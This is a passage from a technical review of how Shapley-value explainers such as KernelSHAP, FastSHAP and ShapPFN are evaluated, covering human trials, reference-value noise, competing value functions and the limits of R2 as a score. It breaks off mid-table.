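An earlier experiment on card fraud is consistent with the audit. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) had professional analysts review real transactions that were hard for a model to classify. They compared three explainers, SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, with conditions that showed only the transaction data or added only the model's score. Two more conditions used random and irrelevant explanations. With 500 transactions per condition, they found no evidence that the three explainers led to better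 decisions than the score alone.

A previous study with the same analysts found that explanations improved accuracy. But half of its transactions were fraudulent, compared with 15% in practice, and it counted every mistake equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real rate and measured the revenue lost to wrong decisions, so a mistake on an expensive order counted for more. Their result is more relevant to the business, but it depends on very few people, since the earlier study had only three analysts. It is also not fully independent of the 2026 audit, because researchers from Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, worked on both.

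Other kinds of explanation have done better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles, first with only an AI's diagnosis to help them, then with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with the explanations. It rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

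Part of this gain could come from seeing the images a second time, because the explanations always came last. The explanations also named and located visual signs that dermatologists already use, which the system had learned from dermatologists' annotations, rather than giving Shapley values. The result suggests that explanations can improve decisions, but not that more accurate feature attributions would.

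People may also need to learn how to use explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 74 studies of people working with AI, comparing each human–AI team with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Teams did 0.31 standard deviations worse than that baseline when people got explanations but never learned whether their decisions were right. With both explanations and feedback, teams did 0.30 standard deviations better than the baseline, although the interval for that estimate included zero.

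None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. The pattern still matters for the audit because Oliveira e Silva and colleagues don't describe any step where participants learned the correct answers. Analysts who get regular feedback at work might benefit more.

A simpler reason explanations don't help may be that people don't read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people online to predict whether students would drop out of university. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw it didn't follow it. They admit they hid the instruction too well, and it appeared in an easy case where the AI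 agreed with everyone's first choice. But if people barely look at an explanation, a trial can't show much about whether the explanation's accuracy matters.

Guo and colleagues add that some tasks leave little room for improvement. In one study they reanalyzed, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgments captured, so it was unsurprising that accuracy hardly changed. Guo and colleagues recommend estimating the possible gain before running a trial.

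### Persuasive but false explanations

Human trials have a more basic weakness as a measure of fidelity, because a false explanation can do well in them. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed another study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting words with LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with no explanation, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the two confidence intervals overlapped. The random highlights did not describe the model, so the 7-point gain must have come from something else, such as people reading more carefully.

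False explanations can also make decisions worse without people noticing. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, warns that a convincing explanation may hide the factors that influenced the model. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether a language model's answers were correct. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was especially high when participants saw only arguments for an answer, and lowest when they saw arguments on both sides. These were written arguments, not feature attributions, but people can misjudge heatmaps too. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 40% of participants at 70% overlap said they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they predicted it little better than chance.

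People can make good decisions even when an explanation is false. In the attacks that Rawal and colleagues studied, a model decided by race while the explanation attributed its decisions to a harmless feature. Loan officers in a trial could find this explanation clear and approve the right applicants, but they wouldn't learn from it that the model discriminates. Someone has to compare the explanation with the model to discover that.

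A test of usefulness comes closer to measuring fidelity when people make decisions about the model itself. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the task was to judge whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. Showing the five internal features that mattered most to the model raised accuracy by 4 percentage points. Another language model stood in for the human judges, so the example shows how to set up such a test but does not show how well people would do.

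## How accurate the reference values are

R2 is calculated as if the reference values were correct. Jethani and colleagues called their converged KernelSHAP estimates the ground truth, but such estimates can be wrong because KernelSHAP usually runs the model on only some of the coalitions, and because it fills in absent features from only some of the available data rows.

The delivery model has only four coalitions, so evaluating all of them removes the first error, but the second remains. Suppose the company has thousands of past deliveries, half with distance 1 and traffic 0 and half with distance 3 and traffic 2. If the background is a single row of the first kind, the exact Shapley values for the delivery at 4 km and traffic level 3 are 10.5 minutes for distance and 7.5 for traffic. With a single row of the second kind, they are 4.5 and 3.5. The Shapley values for a larger background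 set are the averages over its rows, so the full records give 7.5 and 5.5, as before. But a random sample of 100 rows will rarely contain exactly 50 of each kind, so its value for distance will typically be off by about 0.3 minutes. Only more rows can reduce that error, and halving it takes 400 rows.

Published reference values can contain different kinds of error. SHAP's default budget covers every coalition for up to 11 features, and Sena and Azevedo tested ShapPFN on datasets with at most 11 columns. Unless they lowered the default, their reference values had no error from sampling coalitions, and any inaccuracy came from the choice of 150 background rows. Alkhatib and colleagues used a fixed baseline for ViaSHAP instead of sampled rows, but some of their datasets had far too many features to evaluate every coalition.

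### Convergence of KernelSHAP

When KernelSHAP samples coalitions, its estimates change from run to run. Covert and Lee investigated whether they are also biased, meaning wrong on average over many runs. The original method's regression uses the sample to estimate both how often features appear together in coalitions and a term that depends on the model's outputs. Covert and Lee calculated the frequencies exactly from the kernel weights and estimated only the term that depends on the outputs. They proved that this version, unbiased KernelSHAP, is correct on average and that its variance falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of sampled coalitions.

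A method that is correct on average can still give inaccurate individual estimates. For the four uneven draws in the earlier example, the original method returned 6.25 minutes for distance and 6.75 for traffic. Unbiased KernelSHAP returns 18 and −5 for the same draws, and −3 and 16 for draws with the opposite imbalance. These two results average to 7.5 and 5.5, but neither is useful alone. Distance appears in three of the first four draws instead of two, and the unbiased version counts much of this surplus as an effect of distance, while the original regression adjusts for it.

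On four datasets, the unbiased version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original for the same accuracy. The original's bias was negligible, so Covert and Lee recommend it in practice. Sampling each coalition together with its complement made the original about nine times faster. In the delivery model, the complement of distance alone is traffic alone, so every pair gives exactly 7.5 and 5.5. *PolySHAP* explains why by proving that paired sampling gives the same estimates as a regression with an extra term for every pair of features. That regression fits the delivery model perfectly because the model has no interactions among more than two features.

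Covert and Lee also proposed that sampling stop when the standard deviation of KernelSHAP's least certain attribution falls below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. To estimate that standard deviation for the original method, they compare several short independent runs and assume that the variance keeps falling as 1/n. Their experiments supported this assumption, but they could not prove it. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, noted that error bounds for KernelSHAP had "remained elusive". *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives a sample size, proportional to d log⁴ d for d features, at which the 1/n term accounts for a substantial share of the error. It does not specify the constant, so developers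 still have to check convergence on their own model.

The check matters because common sample sizes can be far too small. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, ran KernelSHAP five times on each of 500 restaurant reviews to explain how a language model classified them as positive or negative. Each word or word fragment was a feature, and a padding symbol replaced absent features, so only the sampling of coalitions could change the results between runs.

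| Sampled coalitions | Spearman correlation between runs | Shared features in the top five | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |

Yang and colleagues then trained an amortized explainer on targets from permutation sampling, which took 184 seconds per review but gave a correlation of 0.84 between runs.

Another option is to choose coalitions less randomly. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions, SHAP first evaluates all 240 coalitions with one or two features present or absent, then draws the other 960 at random from the rest. *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) instead uses 910 of those 960 to cover the next layer, which is every coalition with three features present or absent, and draws only the last 50 at random. If the budget runs out exactly at the end of a layer, every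 run uses the same coalitions and gives the same answer. That answer can still be wrong, and repeating the run will not reveal the error.

### Exact values and recent benchmarks

Researchers prefer to test estimators against exact Shapley values. These are available for models with few features and for decision trees, whose structure makes the calculation faster. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) object in *Verified SHAP* that results on such models may not carry over to realistic neural networks. Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, finds exact values for neural networks without evaluating every coalition separately. It calculates a guaranteed range for the network's output over each group of coalitions, then splits the groups until the ranges are narrow enough.

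For example, in the delivery model, adding distance to a coalition gives a gain of between 5 and 10 minutes, so its Shapley value must lie between 5 and 10. If we split the coalitions by whether they include traffic, the gain is exactly 5 in one group and exactly 10 in the other. Each group has a weight of one half, so the Shapley value is 7.5.

SHAP's exact method ran out of memory beyond about a million coalitions. VeriSHAP found exact values for up to 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) coalitions. For one dataset with 60 features, it narrowed each Shapley value to within 10% of the network's output. It failed to produce useful bounds on three datasets with fewer features, so the number of features alone doesn't determine whether it works.

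Boetius and colleagues used their exact values to compare estimators. LeverageSHAP, a 2025 method that samples coalitions with different probabilities, was more accurate than KernelSHAP. The accuracy of TreeMSR, which fits decision trees to the sampled coalition values, varied a lot between datasets. The comparison used a single row of averages as the background, so the ranking reflects only errors from sampling coalitions.

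Other recent benchmarks cover more models but need several kinds of reference. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses 54 datasets. Its exact values come from evaluating every coalition for up to 25 features and from exact formulas for larger tree models. There were no exact values for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so the paper uses insertion and deletion curves instead. The benchmark also includes neural networks, because explaining tree models may favor estimators that are themselves built from trees.

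In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) tested estimators on 15 explanation tasks with 13 to 111 features, using 30 random seeds and budgets of 256 to 8,192 coalitions. Their method, which chooses each new pair of coalitions based on earlier results, had the lowest average error at every budget. They report the squared error divided by the sum of the squared exact values. The denominator in R2 is instead the sum of squared deviations of the exact values from their mean, which is never larger, so an error of 0.01 in this benchmark corresponds to an R2 of at most 0.99.

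KernelSHAP's error depends heavily on the task. In *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025), a similar regression method reached a relative error of about 0.005 with 200 samples and ten features, but the number of samples needed grew sharply with more features. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), KernelSHAP's average error ranged from 0.00000002 on real-estate data to 0.003 on bike rentals. Even with a good benchmark result, it is therefore still necessary to check the reference values on the model being explained.

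### The highest R2 a noisy reference allows

Errors in the reference limit the score of even a perfect explainer. Suppose each reference value is the exact Shapley value plus a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to the exact values. Let V be the variance of the exact values and s the variance of the errors. An explainer that returns the exact values differs from the reference only by these errors, so its mean squared error is s. The reference values have variance V + s, so over a large test set

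$$R^2_{\max}=1-\frac{s}{V+s}=\frac{V}{V+s}$$

With V = 0.04 and s = 0.002, the ceiling is 0.04/0.042, or about 0.952. On a large test set, an explainer could score higher only by reproducing some of the reference's errors.

Developers can estimate s by computing the reference twice with independent random draws. Subtracting one run from the other cancels the exact values and leaves two independent errors, so the mean squared difference is 2s. If it is 0.004, s is 0.002. If the values from one run have a variance of 0.042, V is 0.042 - 0.002 = 0.04. The Pearson correlation between the two runs also estimates the ceiling, because the runs share V out of a total variance of V + s.

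The same numbers can be used to correct a reported score. If an explainer has an R2 of 0.93 against this reference, its mean squared error is 0.07 × 0.042 = 0.00294, of which 0.002 comes from the reference. If the explainer's own errors are unrelated to the reference's, they account for the remaining 0.00094, and its R2 against the exact values would be about 0.977. Averaging five independent reference runs would reduce s to 0.0004 and raise the ceiling to 0.990.

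A reference that meets Covert and Lee's 1% stopping rule usually has an R2 ceiling close to 1. The ceiling is lower when one feature has a large Shapley value and all the others have values of zero, because the spread of the values is then small compared with the gap between the largest and smallest. Even in that case, if every attribution had the largest error the rule allows, the ceiling would be 0.999 with 10 features and 0.978 with 220. ViaSHAP's lowest R2 was 0.333, on a dataset with 220 features. If its reference met a similar standard, noise in the reference would explain very little of that low score.

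Comparing two runs reveals only errors that differ between them. If both runs use the same complete layers of coalitions, as Kelodjou and colleagues suggest, the estimate of s will be zero no matter how wrong the values are. If both runs use the same background rows, the estimate will include only error from the choice of coalitions.

### When explainer and reference share a background set

This problem also arises when a developer uses the same sample of background rows both to train the explainer and to compute its reference. Suppose the delivery company draws ten rows and happens to get seven with distance 1 and traffic 0. The exact Shapley values for those ten rows are 8.7 minutes for distance and 6.3 for traffic. An explainer that learns these values will match the reference perfectly, even though the company's full records give 7.5 and 5.5.

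To see the effect on R2, suppose the explainer returns the exact Shapley values for its own background sample. Let V again be 0.04, and let the choice of rows add an error with variance 0.002. Three references then give three different scores:

| Background rows for the reference | R2 |
|---|---|
| the same sample | 1 |
| all available rows | 0.95 |
| another sample of the same size | 0.905 |

The score of 1 leaves out an error that is visible against the second reference. The third score underrates the explainer, because error in the new sample also lowers the score.

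A shared background set is still right for comparing algorithms, and the benchmarks for *QuadraSHAP* (2026) use the same value function for every method. But a developer who presents the attributions as a comparison with typical deliveries also needs to know whether the sampled rows are typical. Checking this requires a reference computed from all the rows or, if that isn't possible, from several new samples.

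### Different explanations of the same prediction

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much the choice of background rows affects KernelSHAP explanations. They used four datasets (two on credit, one on diabetes and one on income) and five types of model. For each test input, they kept the model fixed and ran KernelSHAP five times, each time with a new sample of 100 background rows. They compared all ten pairs of runs and counted how often the difference exceeded a threshold derived from randomly generated explanations.

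The share of pairs whose Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) exceeded the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. Rankings were much less stable. The next table gives the results for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. Hwang and colleagues did not report how often the leading feature changed on the income data.

| Dataset | Features | Top-three difference above threshold | Different leading feature |
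|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 24% | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

The contrast between 0% and 49% comes partly from the thresholds. Hwang and colleagues' formula gives a distance threshold of about 0.125 for Give Me Some Credit. Explanations from 100 random rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those based on the full training data, so 0% is unsurprising. The top-three threshold is much stricter, since replacing one feature exceeds it. But the 42.9% doesn't depend on a threshold. If a bank gave applicants only the most important reason for a decision, two runs would often produce different reasons. Small errors can change the top reason when several attributions are almost equal, and R2 can still be high.

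The study also separates the error from sampling background rows from the error from sampling coalitions. On the three datasets with at most ten features, KernelSHAP evaluated every coalition, so the differences came from the choice of background rows. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training rows reduced the disagreement to about zero. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the sample from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the top-three figure from 49% to 19%. German Credit has 65,536 coalitions, of which KernelSHAP sampled at most 1,024. The top-three figure for the two neural networks there levelled off at about 9% to 13%, even with the full training data as background, because the sampled coalitions still varied.

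Clustering the background data makes the explanations more stable. When Hwang and colleagues used K-means clustering to summarize the training data as 100 representative points, the explanations hardly changed between runs. On Give Me Some Credit, however, the clustered explanations were on average 0.026 to 0.051 away from the full-data explanations, roughly three to eight times as far as explanations computed with random rows. For the decision tree, the top-three difference from the full-data explanation exceeded the threshold in 89% of comparisons with clustering and 6% with random rows.

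The tree result is the most reliable, because some of the neural networks' outputs differed slightly between the sampled and full-data runs. The clustered points also define a different value function, so the distance is not an estimation error relative to that function. But a developer who wants attributions relative to the full data could easily miss the difference, because two reference runs with clustered backgrounds would agree closely, and an explainer trained on the same points could reach an R2 close to 1.

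## Which definition of absence the reference uses

A reference can be free of sampling error and still be only one of several exact answers. Clustering the background changes the rows that supply values for absent features, but researchers also disagree about how to use those rows. Most of the debate concerns three value functions. For an input x and a coalition S, they are

$$\begin{aligned}v_{\text{baseline}}(S)&=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S})\\ v_{\text{marginal}}(S)&=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\\ v_{\text{conditional}}(S)&=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]\end{aligned}$$

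Here b is a fixed reference row, X is a random row of the data, and S̄ is the set of absent features. The FastSHAP tests used the fixed-baseline and marginal versions. KernelSHAP normally uses the marginal version, also called interventional. The conditional, or observational, version averages only over rows that match the input on the present features.

The delivery company's full records again contain equal numbers of the same two kinds of delivery, plus the one at 4 km and traffic level 3. The baseline row has the average distance, 2 km, and the average traffic level, 1.

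| Value function | None present | Distance | Traffic | Both | Shapley value of distance | Shapley value of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 16 | 22 | 20 | 30 | 8 | 6 |
| Marginal | 17 | 22 | 20 | 30 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Conditional | 17 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The first two rows differ because the model multiplies distance by traffic, so its output for the average delivery (16 minutes) is not its average output (17). The two rows would agree if the model were linear. In the conditional row, the features split the 13 minutes equally because either one is enough to identify the delivery. No other record has a distance of 4 km, and no other has the same traffic level.

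### Arguments for fixed baselines and marginal values

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that this variety makes the usual uniqueness result meaningless. Shapley's conditions apply to the value function v, while users care about the model f. A feature the model never uses can still change the conditional v if it is correlated with one the model does use, like the duplicate column in the earlier example. The null player condition therefore doesn't guarantee the unused feature a value of zero.

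They found this in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model uses only three of its ten features, but conditional values also gave credit to the other seven. These values were also sensitive to noise. If a tiny amount were added to the data, no two patients would match on any feature, and all ten features would get equal attributions, as in the delivery example. Counting nearby values as matches avoids this, but then the attributions depend on how close values must be to count as a match.

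Sundararajan and Najmi also report that the conditional values for a small ensemble of trees did not equal the average of the individual trees' values. That can happen only if the trees are explained over different sets of features. Over the same set, conditional values are additive, because the conditional average of a sum is the sum of the conditional averages.

Their preferred alternative is the fixed baseline. They proved that, subject to some technical conditions, it is the only method that meets a list of requirements on the model itself. For instance, a feature the model doesn't use must get zero, and switching a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit must not change the values. Marginal values average fixed-baseline values over many baselines, so they also give unused features zero.

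The proof doesn't determine which baseline to use. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this flexibility useful because a bank, for example, could set the baseline age to the applicant's own age, so that the explanation attributes the model's output only to things the applicant can change. In many tables, though, no row is an obvious neutral baseline.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends marginal values with a causal argument. It distinguishes the features of a real object from the numbers fed into the model. A long trip and heavy traffic may have a common cause in the real world, but the input numbers cause the model's output regardless of how the real features are related. To measure the effect of one number, we should therefore set it by hand and let the others vary as they usually do. Typing 4 into the distance field doesn't change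 what traffic we expect, although learning that a real trip is 4 km long may.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average and used the marginal average as an approximation, which is exact when features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average is the right definition, and they wanted to stop other researchers from "improving" it. Some researchers still develop conditional methods. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional values, warns that marginal values can mislead when features are strongly dependent.

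### R2 between two exact explainers

A small example shows how much the choice can matter for R2. Suppose the model is f = x₁ and ignores a second feature, x₂. Both features are standard normal with correlation r. The marginal attributions are x₁ and 0.

For the conditional attributions, the value of the empty coalition is 0. With x₁ present, the value is x₁, whether or not x₂ is present too. With only x₂ present, the best guess for x₁ is r·x₂, so that is the value. The second feature therefore adds r·x₂ when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. The first feature adds x₁ or x₁ − r·x₂. Averaging over the two orders gives

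$$\phi_1=x_1-\tfrac{r\,x_2}{2},\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac{r\,x_2}{2}$$

At r = 0.9, the marginal attributions for the input (1, 1) are 1 and 0, and the conditional attributions are 0.55 and 0.45. For the input (1, −1), the conditional attributions are 1.45 and −0.45, because a high x₁ is more surprising when x₂ is low.

Now score an exact marginal explainer against an exact conditional reference, pooling both features over many inputs. Each attribution is off by r·x₂/2, so the expected squared errors are r²/4 per feature and r²/2 in total. The reference values average zero, and their expected squares are 1 − 3r²/4 for the first feature and r²/4 for the second, or 1 − r²/2 in total. This gives

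$$R^2=1-\frac{r^2/2}{1-r^2/2}$$

If the conditional explainer is scored against the marginal reference instead, the error is the same but the squared spread is 1, so R2 is 1 − r²/2.

| Correlation r | Marginal explainer, conditional reference | Conditional explainer, marginal reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Neither explainer is wrong. A score of 0.32 would suggest a badly trained network, but more training or more sampled coalitions would not raise it. When the correlation is only 0.3, a developer could use the wrong reference and still report an R2 of 0.95.

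### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right value function depends on the purpose of the explanation. Marginal values describe the particular model, while conditional values also describe the relations in the data.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict whether people will die within five years. Body mass index is not an input to the model. When they added it to the explanation, its marginal value was zero, but it received conditional credit and the other features received less. Conditional values could therefore help show whether a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its developers left out, but they would mislead someone who wants to know which columns the model uses.

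Two experiments illustrate the different purposes. In the first, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, then ran a deletion test that replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with averages. The predicted risk fell much faster when they chose the features by the marginal ranking than by the conditional one.

That result is nearly guaranteed because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, and in a linear function a feature's marginal value is exactly the change from setting it to its average. The experiment confirms that marginal values measure the effect on the model of changing one feature alone, but real applicants can rarely change one feature without changing others related to it.

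The second experiment used gene-expression data from leukemia patients. Chen and colleagues chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they gave credit even to genes that the model had dropped. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want to recover more of them. Training an elastic net instead can have a similar effect, because this linear model spreads weight over correlated genes.

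If fidelity means describing what the model does, these results favor marginal values. Chen and colleagues also recommend being true to the model for most explanations. But that conclusion holds only if the model's behavior on the inputs used to compute marginal values is worth describing.

### Rows that never occur

Marginal replacement combines some features of the explained input with other features of a random row. In a table with height and weight, this can pair a toddler's height with an adult's weight. A fixed baseline can create equally odd rows. The model's outputs on such unfamiliar rows may be arbitrary, but the Shapley values still depend on them.

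Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. The models f = x₁ and g = 11x₁ − 10x₂ give the same prediction for every real row. For the input (1, 1), with both features averaging zero, the marginal attributions are 1 and 0 for f but 11 and −10 for g. The conditional attributions are 0.5 and 0.5 for both models. An explainer that always gave g the attributions of f would have an R2 of about 0.10 against a marginal reference, even though f and g make the same predictions on real data.

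Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) give a general version of this argument in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. When the features obey a constraint, anyone can rewrite a model in many ways that change its outputs only on inputs that violate the constraint. Marginal values can differ between these versions, while conditional values stay the same. A model's owner can therefore change a marginal explanation without changing decisions about real people, which weakens audits based on marginal values.

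A defender of marginal values can reply that g does have coefficients of 11 and −10, and that its predictions would go badly wrong if the two columns diverged. Frye and colleagues respond that marginal values are a poor way to study such dependence, because mixing rows at random is not a controlled experiment. A complex network may produce erratic outputs on the mixed rows for reasons that have little to do with the feature in question. *InstaSHAP* (2025) makes the related criticism that fixed-baseline and marginal methods put too much weight on a model's algebraic form and too little on the statistics of the data.

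Frye and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which they knew why some rows were unusual. Each of 10,000 rows had 20 features. In 99% of the rows, all the features were noisy copies of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features copied the opposite value. A model called an isolation forest detected these outliers perfectly, so a good explanation should give the first five features the largest attributions.

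Marginal values failed to do so for about a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed much less often. Mixed rows caused the marginal values' failures. A row that combines features that copy 0 with features that copy 1 looks like an outlier even if both original rows were normal, so the model reports outliers that the explainer created.

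This is strong evidence that marginal values can mislead even when the model works perfectly. But it is a favorable case for conditional values, because the researchers generated the data and could sample from the exact conditional distributions, which users with real data have to estimate.

In another test, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features and measured how much each feature improved accuracy. The results closely matched the original forest's conditional values, averaged over people. Conditional values can therefore show which features carry information about the outcome, but these are not necessarily the features a given model uses.

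### Definitions behind the published scores

ViaSHAP's fixed baseline and ShapPFN's random rows define different value functions, though both give values that are closer to being true to the model. Alkhatib and colleagues standardize numerical features to have an average of zero, so their zero baseline is an average row for those columns. Sena and Azevedo, citing Janzing and colleagues, say their method uses the interventional definition, and their KernelSHAP reference uses it too.

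For f = x₁, the target attributions are x₁ and 0 under both methods. For the first delivery, however, ViaSHAP's value function gives 8 and 6 minutes, while ShapPFN's gives 7.5 and 5.5, so their R2 scores measure agreement with different targets. Neither score measures how close the attributions are to conditional values, and in tables with strongly correlated columns the two could be far apart.

Both networks process filled-in rows during training, so these rows are closer to their training data than they would be to an ordinary model's. But the Shapley loss doesn't make the networks' outputs on these rows correct predictions for real cases, because many of the rows don't correspond to any real case.

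Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the value function along with the attributions. For a score against reference values, the report should include the value functions of both the reference and the explainer.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found in their audit that some definitions of absence are harder to approximate than others, even when the network and its reference use the same one. The table shows the average overlap between each network's most important features and those of its matching reference. For the top feature, this is the share of cases where both have the same feature in first place.

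| Definition | Same top feature | Overlap in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Mean baseline | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Marginal | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Conditional | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Counterfactual | 0.53 | 0.70 |

They describe the agreement as high overall, but the counterfactual network ranked a different feature first in almost half of the cases. Near-ties may be part of the problem, since conditional values spread credit over correlated features, as with 0.55 and 0.45 above, and a small error can then change which one comes first. The value functions may also be harder to learn. A fixed baseline uses the same row for every coalition, while conditional replacement needs different rows for each input and coalition, and counterfactual replacement requires a search for inputs that get a chosen prediction. The audit doesn't separate these possible causes.

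### Conditional values from tabular foundation models

The main practical obstacle to a conditional reference is computing the conditional average. Most combinations of feature values occur rarely or never, so there are few matching rows to average. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports the argument that only the conditional approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability, but adds that it is hard to compute for general data and models.

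One way to estimate v(S) is to train a second model, by regression, to predict f's output from the features in S. This works because v(S) is a conditional average, which is the prediction with the lowest expected squared error. But each coalition needs its own model, and training thousands of neural networks takes too long. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) instead uses TabPFN, the larger model on which nanoTabPFN is based. TabPFN was pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets and can handle each coalition without retraining.

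The first test used artificial data with eight normally distributed features, where the exact conditional Shapley values are known. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods. Methods that assume normally distributed data did better still, but they had the advantage that the assumption was true.

Real data have no known conditional values to compare with, so on five real datasets Olsen and Christensen instead used the average squared difference between the model's prediction for an input and the estimated value of each coalition, where lower is better. On abalone measurements with seven features and an average correlation of 0.89, TabPFN scored about 1.14, the best earlier method scored 1.17, and drawing the absent features independently of those present scored 8.68. The last score shows that marginal values are a very poor estimate of conditional ones when features are strongly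 correlated, but it doesn't show that marginal values are wrong.

TabPFN was also much faster. On a version of the abalone data with eight features, it took about 4 minutes, while the best earlier method took almost 12 hours, although they ran on different hardware.

TabPFN did worse when the explained model was built from decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps. Olsen and Christensen call it only marginally worse than tree-based regression in these cases. That is fair for the income dataset, where TabPFN scored 0.029 and the best tree-based method 0.026. But on the wine dataset, TabPFN's best score was 0.129 and random forests scored 0.071.

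These tests covered every coalition, which limited them to tables with at most 14 features, but the estimated conditional averages can still be wrong. The score on real data doesn't measure the size of this error. Even exact conditional averages would have a positive score, because the features present rarely determine the prediction completely. Developers can use the score to rank estimators, but they can't use it alone to find out how close a conditional reference is to the exact Shapley values, or what R2 a perfect explainer could reach against it.

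## What a high R2 can conceal

Even if the reference values are exact and everyone accepts their value function, very different errors can produce the same R2 because it reduces them to one number. With 50 test inputs and ten features, for example, a single score summarizes 500 attributions.

### A feature that disappears

Suppose a loan model has four features, and an applicant's exact Shapley values are 0.50, 0.06, 0.05 and −0.01. An explainer returns 0.50, 0, 0.05 and −0.01. It is right about three features but assigns no effect to the second most important one. The squared error is 0.0036 and the squared deviations of the reference values from their mean sum to 0.1662, so R2 is 0.978.

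The score is high because the first feature accounts for about three quarters of the spread, and the missing attribution is small in comparison. The table shows this explainer and three others.

| Explainer's attributions | R2 | Cosine similarity | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0, 0.05, −0.01 | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.80 |
| 0.44, 0.06, 0.05, −0.01 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0.515, 0.015, 0.065, 0.005 | 0.984 | 0.995 | 0.80 |
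| 0.50, 0, 0, 0 | 0.963 | 0.988 | 0.77 |

The second explainer has the same R2 as the first, but its only error is understating the largest attribution by 12%. The third is the first with FastSHAP's correction, which spreads the missing 0.06 evenly over the features. Its attributions have the correct sum and its R2 is higher, but the second feature still ranks third and the last feature now has the wrong sign.

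The fourth explainer returns only the largest attribution and still scores 0.963, the same average that Sena and Azevedo reported for ShapPFN. The match is a coincidence, but the score alone can't rule out an explainer that gets only the largest attribution right.

If the bank tells applicants only the main reason for a decision, the missing feature makes no difference. But if that feature is age, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model ignores it. Testing more applicants wouldn't necessarily help, because an explainer that always returned zero for age could have a high R2 for every applicant.

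### Combining inputs and features

For the two deliveries in the first section, R2 was 0.82 when averaged over inputs and 0.987 when pooled. Researchers can also calculate it separately for each feature across all inputs, which can give a very different result.

Suppose a delivery model also uses rainfall, and a dispatcher wants explanations only for late deliveries. The exact Shapley values, in minutes, are:

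| Late delivery | Distance | Traffic | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 0 |
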